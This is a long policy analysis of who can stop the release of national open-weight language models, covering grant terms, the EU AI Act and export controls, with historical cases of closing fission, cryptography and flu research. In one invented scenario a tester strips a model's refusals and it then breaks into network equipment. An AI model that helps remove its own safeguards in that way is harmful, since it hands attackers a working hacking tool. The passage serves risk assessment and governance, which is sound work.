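A bad test result or a high estimate of marginal risk matters only if someone then keeps the weights private, and it is often hard to tell who can do that. The minister who announced a model may have no authority over the university that built it. A junior engineer without any authority may still be able to publish the weights in a minute.

### Five questions

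1. **Who owns the weights?** The owner can license them to the public or refuse to. If several organisations own them together, they need an agreement about who may do what.
2. **Who controls the repository account?** On Hugging Face, anyone with permission to write to an organisation's account can make a model public. Other people may have copies on the supercomputer or on their own servers.
3. **Who may waive the funding term?** This is usually whoever could sign an amendment for the funder, and rarely the official who talks to the team each week.
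4. **Who can order a halt?** A superior, a regulator or a court might.
5. **Who pays if the project breaks the term?**

Anyone with a copy of the weights and the password to a publishing account can release the model, so stopping a release requires the cooperation of everyone who has both. In a project with 12 account holders, any one of them could release the model, whatever the contracts provide. The easiest precaution is to cut that number to two or three before the final training run ends.

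### Who decides in five arrangements

| Model | Owner of the weights | Account | Who may waive the term | Who can order a halt | Who pays for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Probably ETH Zurich and EPFL | Swiss AI, the universities' joint initiative | Probably no term to waive | The heads of the universities; the ETH Board could press them | Probably nobody |
| ALIA | BSC or the Spanish state, depending on their agreement | BSC | The State Secretariat for Digitalisation and AI | The State Secretariat, or BSC's management | BSC or the Spanish budget, if EU auditors object |
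| A Korean consortium | The company that leads it | The company | The Ministry of Science and ICT | The company; the ministry can lower its score or take back processors | The company |
| EUROPA | Probably Domyn and the Fraunhofer institutes | Not announced; probably Domyn | Not announced; the Commission or EuroHPC | Domyn; the Commission, under the AI Act | Domyn and its partners |
| Falcon | The Technology Innovation Institute | The institute | No outside funder | The institute, or the council above it | Nobody |

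**Apertus** has no publicly named decision-maker, and the initiative behind it has more than ten member institutions and over 800 researchers. EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*, written before the first release, names Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich and Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL as leaders but does not state who could cancel the release. Swiss law gives the two federal universities the exclusive right to use software that their employees write at work, so the professors probably do not own the model personally, though whether weights count as software is as uncertain here as it is under EMBAG.

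If EPFL wanted to publish a version and ETH Zurich did not, any contract between them about joint results would settle the matter. Until the dispute was settled, the outcome would depend on who had the file. The ETH Board is the obvious body to resolve such a dispute because it supervises both universities and has promised the initiative money for 2025 to 2028. The computing centre could lock the files on its machine, but it belongs to ETH Zurich and would probably not act against the university.

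In ALIA, staff at BSC in Barcelona would see a worrying test result, but the official who could change the policy is in Madrid. BSC is a public consortium of the Spanish state, the Catalan government and a Catalan university. The science ministry is responsible for the state's share, while the State Secretariat that directs ALIA is in the ministry for digital transformation. One ministry can therefore give instructions about the model and another about the centre that has the files. In an emergency, BSC's director could tell staff not to upload anything and ask for approval afterwards.

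A Korean company such as LG owns its model, publishes it from its own account and can decide to withhold it. The ministry asked for openness, so it could excuse the company from it. Stopping LG from publishing a model would be harder. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the ministry order companies to correct breaches of the act, but publishing a capable model is not necessarily a breach. A stronger power, if one exists, would be in the project agreement.

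Falcon has the shortest chain of authority, from the institute to Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council to the emirate's leadership, so one telephone call could stop a release. But no funder, auditor or partner outside that chain is in a position to object if the leadership wants the publicity and plays down a test result.

**EUROPA** has the most bodies on the funder's side. The Commission chose the winner, EuroHPC supplies the machine time, and the challenge ran under a project called AI-BOOST, as EuroHPC JU (2026) explained when the challenge opened. Neither these bodies nor Domyn have announced who could excuse the consortium from publishing. Domyn released a smaller model, Domyn Edge, on 20 October 2026 after training it on Leonardo, 葉 reports, and will probably publish EUROPA's weights from the same account.

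Suppliers of training data may also be able to block a release. According to Money.bg's *Ferrari на изкуствения интелект*, Domyn's chief executive expected to sign the first data agreements with governments within weeks of the award. If one of those governments forbids the release of any model from which people could extract its documents, that restriction would conflict with Domyn's promise to the Commission to release open weights.

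### Ownership and security in the European grant agreement

The European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026) is the standard grant agreement for Horizon Europe. AI-BOOST is a Horizon Europe project, according to Cineca's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, but Domyn may not have signed the standard agreement. Contest winners are bound by whatever terms the organisers passed on, and EuroHPC may have its own terms. The standard agreement is still the best available guide to what a European funder can normally do.

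Participants in a Commission grant, not the Commission, own the results they generate. "Results" covers any effect of the project, "tangible or intangible", so it includes weights. If several participants trained a model together and nobody can separate their contributions, they own it jointly. Each joint owner may license the model without the others' consent, but only if it gives them 45 days' notice and fair compensation and does not let the recipient sub-license. Apache 2.0 gives every recipient the right to sub-license, so any joint owner can block a release under it unless the partners have agreed otherwise.

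Participants must publicise their results "as soon as feasible", subject to intellectual property, security rules and legitimate interests. A participant that wants to publish must give the others at least 15 days' notice. Any of them may object within 15 days, and publication must wait if the objector can show that publishing would significantly harm its own legitimate interests. Danger to the public is not in itself a ground for objection, but a research institute could argue that having its name on a model used for attacks would seriously harm it.

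The security clauses give the funder something closer to a veto, but the funder has to act early. Both sides must keep confidential any material identified in writing as sensitive. If the funder has attached a security recommendation that restricts disclosure, the participants need its written approval before they publish. Officials normally attach such recommendations during pre-grant checks, before the model exists. At that stage, an official could ask for a recommendation that covers the weights until testing is finished.

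The best ground for stopping a release is a clause about foreign control. Where a call restricts participation or control for reasons of strategic interest or security, participants need the funder's prior approval to license their results to organisations in ineligible countries. The Frontier challenge admitted only companies under EU control. Read literally, the clause would require approval for any Apache release, because that licence grants rights to everyone in the world. Domyn could reply that the competition's requirement for open weights already amounts to approval. That argument is persuasive in ordinary circumstances, but much less so if the test results arrived after the call.

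The funder has limited power to stop a release by suspending the grant. It may suspend a grant for errors, fraud, serious breach of obligations, or a project's loss of scientific or technological relevance, but the general grounds do not include danger. A consortium that was about to publish a hazardous model as promised would be performing the agreement, so the funder would have to find a breach of another obligation, such as a failure to comply with the AI Act. It would also have to send a warning letter and allow 30 days for a reply.

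A funder may find it difficult to waive the release duty even if it wants to. Another clause in the template lets the funder reject an amendment that calls the award into question or treats other applicants unequally. If openness was a condition of entry, a losing bidder could complain that the winner had been excused from the hardest requirement. Postponing the release for three months avoids most of that problem, so a consortium in difficulty is better off asking for a later date before an exemption.

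### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

A grant agreement binds only its signatories, but the AI Act covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model on the EU market. The definition of a provider in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes public authorities and those who supply models free of charge. The act could therefore apply to ETH Zurich, LG and Abu Dhabi's institute when Europeans can download their models. Only the Commission supervises these models under the act, so Spain's AI agency could not use the act to stop ALIA's release.

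Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these rules. It can require documents, obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it, and then request measures. European Commission's *Article 93*, the official text of that last power, lists three:

- steps to comply with the ordinary duties of model makers;
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU;
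- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The word "request" is misleading, because a provider that ignores one risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is less clear when the Commission can request withdrawal or recall. The text makes a request for risk measures depend on an evaluation, but for withdrawal and recall it sets only the general requirement that a request be "necessary and appropriate". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats withdrawal and recall as the most extreme response to non-compliance or serious systemic risk. A developer would argue that the Commission must try milder measures first.

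The law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool, with formal powers to follow if they fail.

Withdrawing a product normally means stopping further supply, and recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it. Domyn could do both quickly if it offered EUROPA only as a hosted service. Once the weights are on Hugging Face, withdrawal would discourage European cloud companies from offering the model, but a recall would achieve little because the developer cannot reach copies already downloaded.

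The Commission's power to restrict a model is therefore most useful before the first release, when its legal basis is least certain. The act defines a provider as someone who has placed a model on the market or put a system into service, and it largely exempts research and testing before that point. On this reading, a consortium that has published nothing is not yet a provider, so the Commission cannot order it to do anything. The Commission could respond that a power to "restrict" a model's availability makes little sense if it can be used only after the weights are public. It could add that developers must notify it of a systemic-risk model as soon as they know the model will cross the compute threshold, possibly months before release. The Commission's reading fits the act's purpose better, but no court has decided the question.

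Article 93 could also help a laboratory under a release condition. If the maker of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a dialogue with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding. A consortium could offer to keep its weights private until a named safeguard exists. If the Commission made this commitment binding, the consortium would have a legal duty to withhold the weights. Its failure to publish would then be much easier to defend, because the standard grant agreement requires participants to comply with EU law.

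For EUROPA, the Commission would be on both sides of that conversation. The AI Office is part of the directorate-general that promotes European AI and helped set up the challenge. This could make a quick settlement easy, since the same officials can talk to the project and to the regulator. But the department that chose the winner would also have to announce the embarrassment.

### Models built only for research

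The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Many national models come from universities, which may assume that this exemption covers their models.

Few national models would qualify for the EU AI Act's exemption for models developed solely for research, because a national model is by definition meant to serve a country. EPFL announced that openness would support Apertus's adoption "across science, government, education, and the private sector", and a canton now uses the model for its official translations. The Apertus team does not appear to rely on the exemption, since it said it had taken the act's transparency duties into account during development.

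Apertus can therefore count as research under the Swiss ordinance and still fall outside the European exemption, which depends on the purpose of the finished model. A university could keep the exemption by giving the weights only to research groups, under terms that forbid non-research uses, but it would lose the exemption by releasing them to everyone.

### A bad result two weeks before release

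In this invented example, a company and two research institutes have a €10 million grant on the standard European terms, and their project description promises open weights on 15 June 2027. The company sends its partners the required notice of publication on 31 May. On 1 June a tester reports that the model, with its refusals trained away, breaks into a common type of network equipment more reliably than any open model the team has tried. The deadlines are those of the template.

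| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 June | The company removes everyone but two people from the repository account and cancels any scheduled upload. It marks the test report and the weights as sensitive, in writing. It tells the institutes and the funder. |
| 2–6 June | A second team repeats the test, and runs it on the best open model with the same tools and effort. |
| 7 June | The three owners meet and decide. |
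| 8 June | The company, as coordinator, asks the funder to amend the agreement with a later release date. |
| 10 June | The consortium announces a postponement for further security testing, without describing the result. |
| 15 June | The promised date passes. It is also the last day on which an institute could object to publication. |
| 1 July | The funder could confirm a suspension of the grant at about this time, if it had sent its warning letter on 1 June. |

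The agreement requires participants to inform each other and the funder immediately of anything likely to delay the project or affect their compliance. Participants should mark the report as sensitive before sending it, because a detailed account of a successful attack would be useful to an attacker. If the model found a flaw that the equipment's maker doesn't know about, they also need to tell the maker or the national computer-security response team. A laboratory result is probably not a "serious incident" that the AI Act requires developers to report. The consortium should still tell the AI Office, because only a dialogue with that office can lead to a binding commitment.

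During these two weeks, the decision rests almost entirely with the owners. The company can withhold the weights by doing nothing, and either institute can block publication by objecting. The funder can agree to a new date but cannot complete a suspension in time, and the AI Office would barely have begun an evaluation. If the company wanted to publish anyway, only its partners, the clause on foreign licences or an urgent court order could stop it. Depending on the country, export-control authorities might also have the power to intervene.

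In two weeks, the team can repeat a test, compare the model with others and postpone the release, but it cannot filter the training data and retrain the model. It could add more refusals, but the tester has just shown that they can be removed. It could open a hosted version on 15 June, with monitoring and filters, or publish a smaller model that passed the same tests. Either would give users something on the promised day and show the funder that the consortium was not using safety as a pretext to keep a valuable asset.

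A delayed release does not automatically reduce the grant. If the funder accepts the new date, there is no breach. If it refuses, it may reduce the grant at the final payment or later, after hearing the consortium's case, in proportion to how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A 5 per cent reduction across all three participants would cost €500,000. If a payment is already due and the funder doubts how much it owes, it can act faster by suspending the payment deadline from the day it notifies the consortium.

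The consortium should avoid asking for suspension of the whole grant, since the EU does not reimburse work done in the meantime. With a team of 40 people who each cost €8,000 a month, it would lose €320,000 a month. Pleading *force majeure*, the legal excuse for events outside anyone's control, would probably fail, because a developer that ran the test must have foreseen that the model might do badly.

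Publishing on time also carries legal risk. Under the template, the funder is not liable for damage that participants cause, and participants must compensate the funder for its losses if they were grossly negligent. A consortium that released the model after receiving the 1 June report would find it hard to deny knowing what the report said.

EUROPA received computing time, so there may be no grant to reduce unless its agreement assigns a monetary value to those hours. The template also lets the EU exclude a participant from future awards, which could cost a company that sells to governments far more than half a million euros.

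## How states closed research they had paid for

No state is publicly known to have stopped the release of a national model because it was dangerous. But governments have closed other kinds of research, and physicists, cryptographers and virologists left good records of who paid for it, who stopped publication, what got out anyway and how long the closure lasted.

### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium atom by a neutron. If each split released more than one new neutron, those could split further atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was working in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their findings on this secret. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs these events from the physicists' letters,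 cables and later interviews.

Fission research received hardly any public money at first. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard did his own experiment at Columbia University on borrowed money, and the US Army and Navy both refused to fund the next stage. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the first federal money for fission, $6,000, to February 1940. Szilard had no grant to threaten anyone with, so he had to rely on persuasion.

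His plan allowed for scientists' need for credit. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so the date of receipt would establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. By early April 1939, leading physicists in the United States and Britain had agreed. Enrico Fermi, who led the main Columbia group, thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he too had held a paper back. The plan still needed the agreement of Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris.

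Joliot refused. Weart gives several reasons:

- Joliot believed in open exchange between scientists of all countries.
- His team doubted that every rival would keep an unprecedented pact, which only two refugees seemed to be promoting.
- They needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power, which they thought much closer than a bomb.
- They expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.
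- They had read an American news release which wrongly implied that the key result was already out.

Joliot's team also had a commercial interest. It assigned its 1939 patents to a French state research agency, according to Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025), a blog post that quotes the memoirs of General Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project.

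In April 1939 the French team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and both governments began to support research. Columbia gave up withholding its results and published as well.

Szilard's appeals had failed, but once war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld their fission work. Americans, still neutral, kept publishing. When Szilard raised the matter with a government committee in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a scientific committee, used that position to ask journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Within weeks, about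 17 months after Szilard's first appeal, Breit's group was deciding which American fission papers could appear, still without a government order.

The physicists' late silence still had an effect. Fermi reluctantly held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and is therefore suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Another physicist delayed a paper describing the route to plutonium, but in June 1940 two Berkeley scientists published the first step on that route because they had not seen the connection. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

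### From wartime silence to a secrecy law

Congress made secrecy permanent with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Act covered all data on making atomic weapons, producing their fuel or using that fuel for power, except what a new Atomic Energy Commission cleared for publication. Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could be executed. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, explains that this information was "born classified", meaning it was secret from the moment someone produced it, without any official decision and no matter who had paid for the work. The first draft of the law would have left basic science free, but nobody could draw a workable line between it and technology.

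The same act contains an early openness clause. It barred the commission's research contracts from including any condition that would "prevent the dissemination of scientific or technical information", except where the law prohibited dissemination. Secrecy law therefore overrode the openness guaranteed in a physicist's federal contract. Similarly, the strength of a modern release condition that gives way to "applicable law" depends on later legislation.

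Officials could also use the law against people who had never taken federal money. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article about the hydrogen bomb, and the magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 the government won a temporary injunction against another magazine, *The Progressive*, but dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. Some officials abused their power to keep information secret. Quist reports in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that in 1947 and 1948 the commission withheld documents about human radiation experiments, partly because of concerns about lawsuits and public opinion.

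Work on reopening the research began before the act. Groves's advisers allowed a fact into the official history of the bomb project, published days after Hiroshima, only if it passed three tests. It had to matter to public understanding or to science. Competent scientists had to know it already or be able to deduce it. It also had to have no real bearing on making bombs, or be something that 15 people, no more than five of them senior, could discover in a good college laboratory within a year.

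That last alternative is an early version of marginal risk. A funder could ask whether a team of ordinary size, using what anyone can download, could build an equally capable model within a year. A committee of senior scientists under Richard Tolman, one of Groves's advisers, refined the idea that autumn. It accepted "already substantially known" and "readily obtainable" as reasons to publish, but rejected "cannot be kept secret", because a fact that rivals would eventually discover could still be worth protecting for a few years. The committee thought close control made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but would weaken the country disastrously over twenty.

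The government had released all the basic science by 1953 and all the information on civilian nuclear power by 1959, according to a later Department of Energy count that Quist cites. American companies wanted to build reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to offer nuclear technology to friendly countries. A new act in 1954 let officials publish anything that posed no "undue risk", replacing a test that had ruled out any harm to security. In August 1955, 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers to a conference in Geneva, as the IAEA's *The Geneva Conference* records. The American delegation handed over eight volumes of reactor blueprints, according to the newspaper report *Industrial Use of Atom*.

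The delegates gave those volumes to the conference's president, Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic programme. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The blueprints may not have contributed to the device, but Quist notes that by helping other countries build reactors, the United States had implicitly accepted the risk that some would make weapons.

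### Cryptography

In the mid-1970s, researchers at Stanford and MIT invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. They had grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which now helps pay for Ai2's open models. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was used to having cryptography almost to itself.

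In 1977, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, giving only his home address, warned the engineers' association IEEE that papers at a forthcoming symposium might break arms export law. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Professors presented some students' papers so that their universities would be legally behind them, and the government did nothing. The NSA's director denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

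The next attempt used patent law. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its professors. Six months later the Patent Office forbade him to disclose how it worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. A senior official objected to that order, writing that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door", according to an internal NSA history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The scrambler's inventors took their story to the press, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*, and the government lifted both orders before the end of 1978.

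The dispute over funding offers a closer parallel to a release condition. In 1980 the NSA reviewed NSF proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two inventors of a leading public-key system, and concluded that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. It invited both men to seek NSA support. The NSF kept Adleman's grant but added a clause requiring him to report any result that might need classification and withhold it for up to 60 days while officials decided. If they had not classified it by then, he could publish. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest and negotiated a milder version. The clause had a trigger for review, a deadline and a default of publication, none of which the Commission has announced for EUROPA.

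The NSA also asked Congress for power to limit publication and did not get it, according to The Encryption Compendium. The agency settled for a voluntary system that a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators had proposed in 1981. Authors could send papers to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and could appeal to a committee if they disagreed with the agency's requests. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or comply. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and both papers' authors reached an agreement with it. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought a voluntary system could lead to a compulsory one. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper would reach print before anyone noticed its importance.

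Wallerstein doubted that the system would work in other fields. Cryptography had a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, few dangerous results, and one agency, the NSA, that knew the subject thoroughly. National models are also few, and dangerous ones would be rare. But a science ministry cannot judge a model's hacking ability as well as the NSA could judge a paper on codes, so it would have to borrow expertise from a body such as the UK's AISI or the American CAISI.

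Controls on products lasted much longer. American law treated encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell strong versions abroad. In 1994 the State Department let people export a book of encryption code freely but required a licence for a floppy disk with the same code. By then the free program PGP, which appeared online in 1991, had spread abroad. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), the agency shifted in the mid-1990s from delaying encryption in communications networks to helping secure them. President Clinton took most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. From January 2000 companies could sell strong products to most countries after one review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government.

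### Bird flu

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals scientists most often use to model human flu. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both teams, and they expected to publish their work in full.

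The NIH sent the papers to a board that advises the American government on biosecurity. In December 2011 the board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work, though it could not require them to. The journals held the papers while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists and health agencies that needed them. Flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause was extended to a year.

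Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta that September, and newspapers had covered it widely by Christmas. Anyone interested in such a virus therefore already knew that it was possible, which was arguably the most important finding, but redaction could still keep the method secret.

The plan failed because officials could not set up a lawful, workable way to share the details with hundreds of people in many countries while keeping them from everyone else. At the end of March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and heard that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than reports had suggested. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's.

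The Dutch government then told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology under European rules, for which he needed a licence. He applied under protest, received it in late April, and *Science* published the paper in June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that the government had been right to require the licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. Few people in the field had known that the Netherlands, which had not funded these experiments, had the power to block the paper, when the country that had paid for them could only ask.

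Refusing money for an experiment is much easier than suppressing its result, and the American government's later controls applied at the funding stage. In 2012 it began to screen grants for research of this kind. From 2014 to 2017 it paused new funding for some experiments that might make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous work of this type.

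| Research | Main funder | How long closing took | Means | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Universities, later the US government | 17 months from the first appeal | Agreement with journals, then a statute | Until 1953 for basic science, 1959 for civilian power; weapons remain secret |
| Cryptography papers | NSF | Never fully closed | Warnings, patent secrecy orders, voluntary review | Months, for the secrecy orders |
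| Encryption products | Companies | Export controls were already in force | Licences | Until about 2000 |
| H5N1 | NIH | About four months after submission | Advice to journals, then a Dutch licence | Three months, for the advice |

No grant agreement written before the work began settled the outcome in any of these cases. People acted after an alarming event, such as an invasion or the arrival of two manuscripts, and opinions could change fast. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit in 1940 that six months earlier he would have opposed the censorship plan. A funder's support for open models would probably change just as fast if a model were ever involved in a serious attack.

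### NSDD-189

The Reagan administration adopted a rule that protects open research. In December 1982, worried that the Soviet Union was gaining from American science, the White House ordered a study to produce a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" research. The resulting *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (September 1985), usually known as NSDD-189, instead says that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If security requires control of federally funded research, agencies must control it by classifying it. They must decide whether to classify before they award a grant, and must review their grants periodically afterwards.

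The directive forbids any other restriction on unclassified research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole soon after the directive appeared. Congress later made such an exception. COGR, an association of American research universities, reported that Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites, and related data to stricter export controls, although nobody had revoked the directive. Universities still rely on the directive forty years later. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021, updated May 2025) takes its definition of fundamental research from NSDD-189.

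Under that definition, fundamental research means work whose results people ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to "industrial development, design, production, and product utilization". Ai2's OLMo models seem to qualify, since Ai2 publishes them as research. If one of them turned out to be dangerous, the NSF could not order Ai2 to withhold the weights on its own authority. It would need a statute, or another agency would have to classify the model, because the NSF has no power to classify. A clause in the award that let the NSF block a release might itself breach the directive. A clause that let Ai2 decide to withhold the weights would be less likely to, because the directive limits only what the government imposes on researchers.

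NSDD-189 is a presidential directive to federal agencies, so a later president could replace it at any time. It has survived partly because it calls for officials to decide whether to classify research before the work starts, when restrictions cause the least disruption. Deciding that early is harder for a model because nobody knows its abilities until training is well under way.

### The human genome

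These cases all involve attempted closure, so they cannot show how often governments close valuable research. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, by contrast made its data public. The NIH, the US Department of Energy and Britain's Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, supplied most of the money. In 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that laboratories would put every stretch of DNA sequence longer than about 1,000 letters into a public database within 24 hours. The main funders then made rapid release a condition of their support.

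The Human Genome Project had strategic value because governments expected it to create a new drug industry. In 1998 a rival company, Celera, set out to sequence the genome with private money and sell access to its data. The public laboratories sped up and kept publishing their data every day, although Celera was free to use it and closing the database could have protected their lead. In March 2000 President Clinton and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, declared that the raw sequence should be free to scientists everywhere, and biotechnology shares fell sharply.

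Openness was easier to defend for the human genome than for fission because few people thought publishing the genome would help anyone build a weapon, while many feared that private owners would patent genes and charge for them. It also helped that the release rule was unusually easy to enforce, since a funder could tell within days whether a laboratory had deposited its data. None of the conditions for national models has a similar deadline.

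Even this field now restricts some of its data. In 2008 researchers showed that they could tell whether a particular person's DNA was in a pooled dataset, and the NIH began requiring researchers to apply for access to such data. In April 2025 it barred institutions in China, Russia and several other countries from the databases that require approval. The reference sequence is still free to download.

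### Where weights differ

In 1939, two groups, in Paris and New York, measured the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other. Keeping such a finding secret works only until someone else makes the same measurement. If a model's weights are withheld, a team that wants an equivalent model must pay for its own training run. Withholding weights therefore gains more time than withholding a measurement, provided nobody else publishes a comparable model. It also hinders science less, because a university can still publish its methods, test results and most of its data.

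After 1954 the United States shared reactor designs widely but kept control of the fuel, which it could count, inspect and take back. Model weights are in some respects more like enriched uranium than like a physics paper, but a state cannot control released weights this way, because nobody can count or take back the copies of a file. The nearest substitute is hosted access, which lets people use a model without receiving its weights.

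The time between publication and use also matters. Governments that read the French paper in April 1939 still needed years and enormous factories to build a bomb, so there was time to react. The encryption programs of the 1990s are a better comparison, because anyone who downloaded PGP could use it the same day, and anyone who downloads a hazardous model can use it at once or as soon as they have rented suitable computers. This strengthens the case for delay before a release and removes almost any reason to restrict a model afterwards. *Science* printed Fouchier's paper about six months after the board's request, which was a short delay for a chance to reconsider, but it could never have withdrawn the paper from its readers after printing it.

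The largest difference from the physics case is that companies also make language models. Breit's plan worked because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, and because the Germans had not already published the same results. Companies have already released stronger open-weight models, so a funder that closed its national model now would be in Columbia's position after the Paris team published, with the drawbacks of secrecy but no benefit from it.

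States have also extended secrecy to private companies' research. In the mid-to-late 1960s, while the born-classified rule was in force, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four American firms to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four complied. A release condition could not stop private research in this way, because it binds only those who accept the funder's money. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability out of public hands would need a law that covers models regardless of who funded them, such as the export controls that some states now apply or are drafting.

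## How export controls on model weights work

Export law applies to anyone who sends a listed item out of the country, no matter who paid for it. Uploading weights to a public website exports them, because people in other countries can download them. A government whose export list covers a model's weights could therefore block their release by a company, a university or its own laboratory, whatever the terms of the grant agreement.

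Most export regimes exempt information that is already public, since a licence can't protect what foreigners can already read. This works well for a textbook, but model weights are private until they are uploaded, so a lawyer has to determine whether the exemption covers the upload itself or only the copies people make afterwards. If it covers only the copies, the developer needs a licence to publish the weights.

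### The American rule of January 2025

In January 2025, days before the end of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department created an export control for the weights of very large models. It gave them the number 4E091 on its list of items that may need a licence. A developer could work out in four steps whether a model needed a licence.

1. **Training compute.** Models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations needed no licence. Apertus 70B used about a sixteenth of that.
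2. **Publication.** Weights that the developer had published were exempt at any size.
3. **Comparison with open models.** An unpublished model was also exempt if it was weaker than the most powerful open-weight model.
4. **Destination.** Any other model needed a licence for every foreign country, with exceptions mainly for companies from the United States and 18 allied countries.

Under the department's regulations, information counts as published once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a website that anyone can visit is enough. Posting model weights this way takes them outside the rules, so an American developer could have trained a model with 10²⁷ operations and uploaded it without asking for permission. Sending the same file privately to a colleague in Brazil before posting it would normally have required a licence.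 The department explained that, for the time being, the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks.

The third step works like DeepSeek's relative threshold. If one company had published a much stronger model, the control would have stopped applying to every weaker closed model that same day.

The definition of "published" also treats the forms of release very differently.

| Form of release | Exempt as published? |
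|---|---|
| Open weights under a permissive licence | Yes |
| Non-commercial licence | Probably, if users may pass the file on |
| Automatic gate | Arguable, since anyone who fills in the form gets the file |
| Manual approval of each user | No |
| Hosted access | The question doesn't arise, because the weights stay with the operator |

TNO plans to know every customer who holds GPT-NL's weights. With a large enough model, TNO would have lost the exemption by limiting access this way, while a developer who released the weights to everyone would have kept it. This is an odd result for a security rule, but it follows from the exemption's purpose, which is to protect publishing.

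American officials can narrow the exemption, as the Commerce Department did in 2020 for computer files that let a machine make the main parts of a gun. Those files stay under export controls even after someone posts them online. A similar rule could cover weights that help with biological weapons.

In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule, so the exemption for open weights was never tested in practice.

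### European and Swiss dual-use law

Regulation (EU) 2021/821 controls the export of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Its definition of export includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the Union, so uploading a listed item to Hugging Face would be an export.

The 2025 edition of the EU's export control list has no entry specifically for language models. The closest entries cover software specially designed to create or control tools for breaking into computers, and technology for producing certain dangerous pathogens. A general-purpose model that can write effective cyberattacks is not specially designed for that purpose, but a version fine-tuned only for hacking might be.

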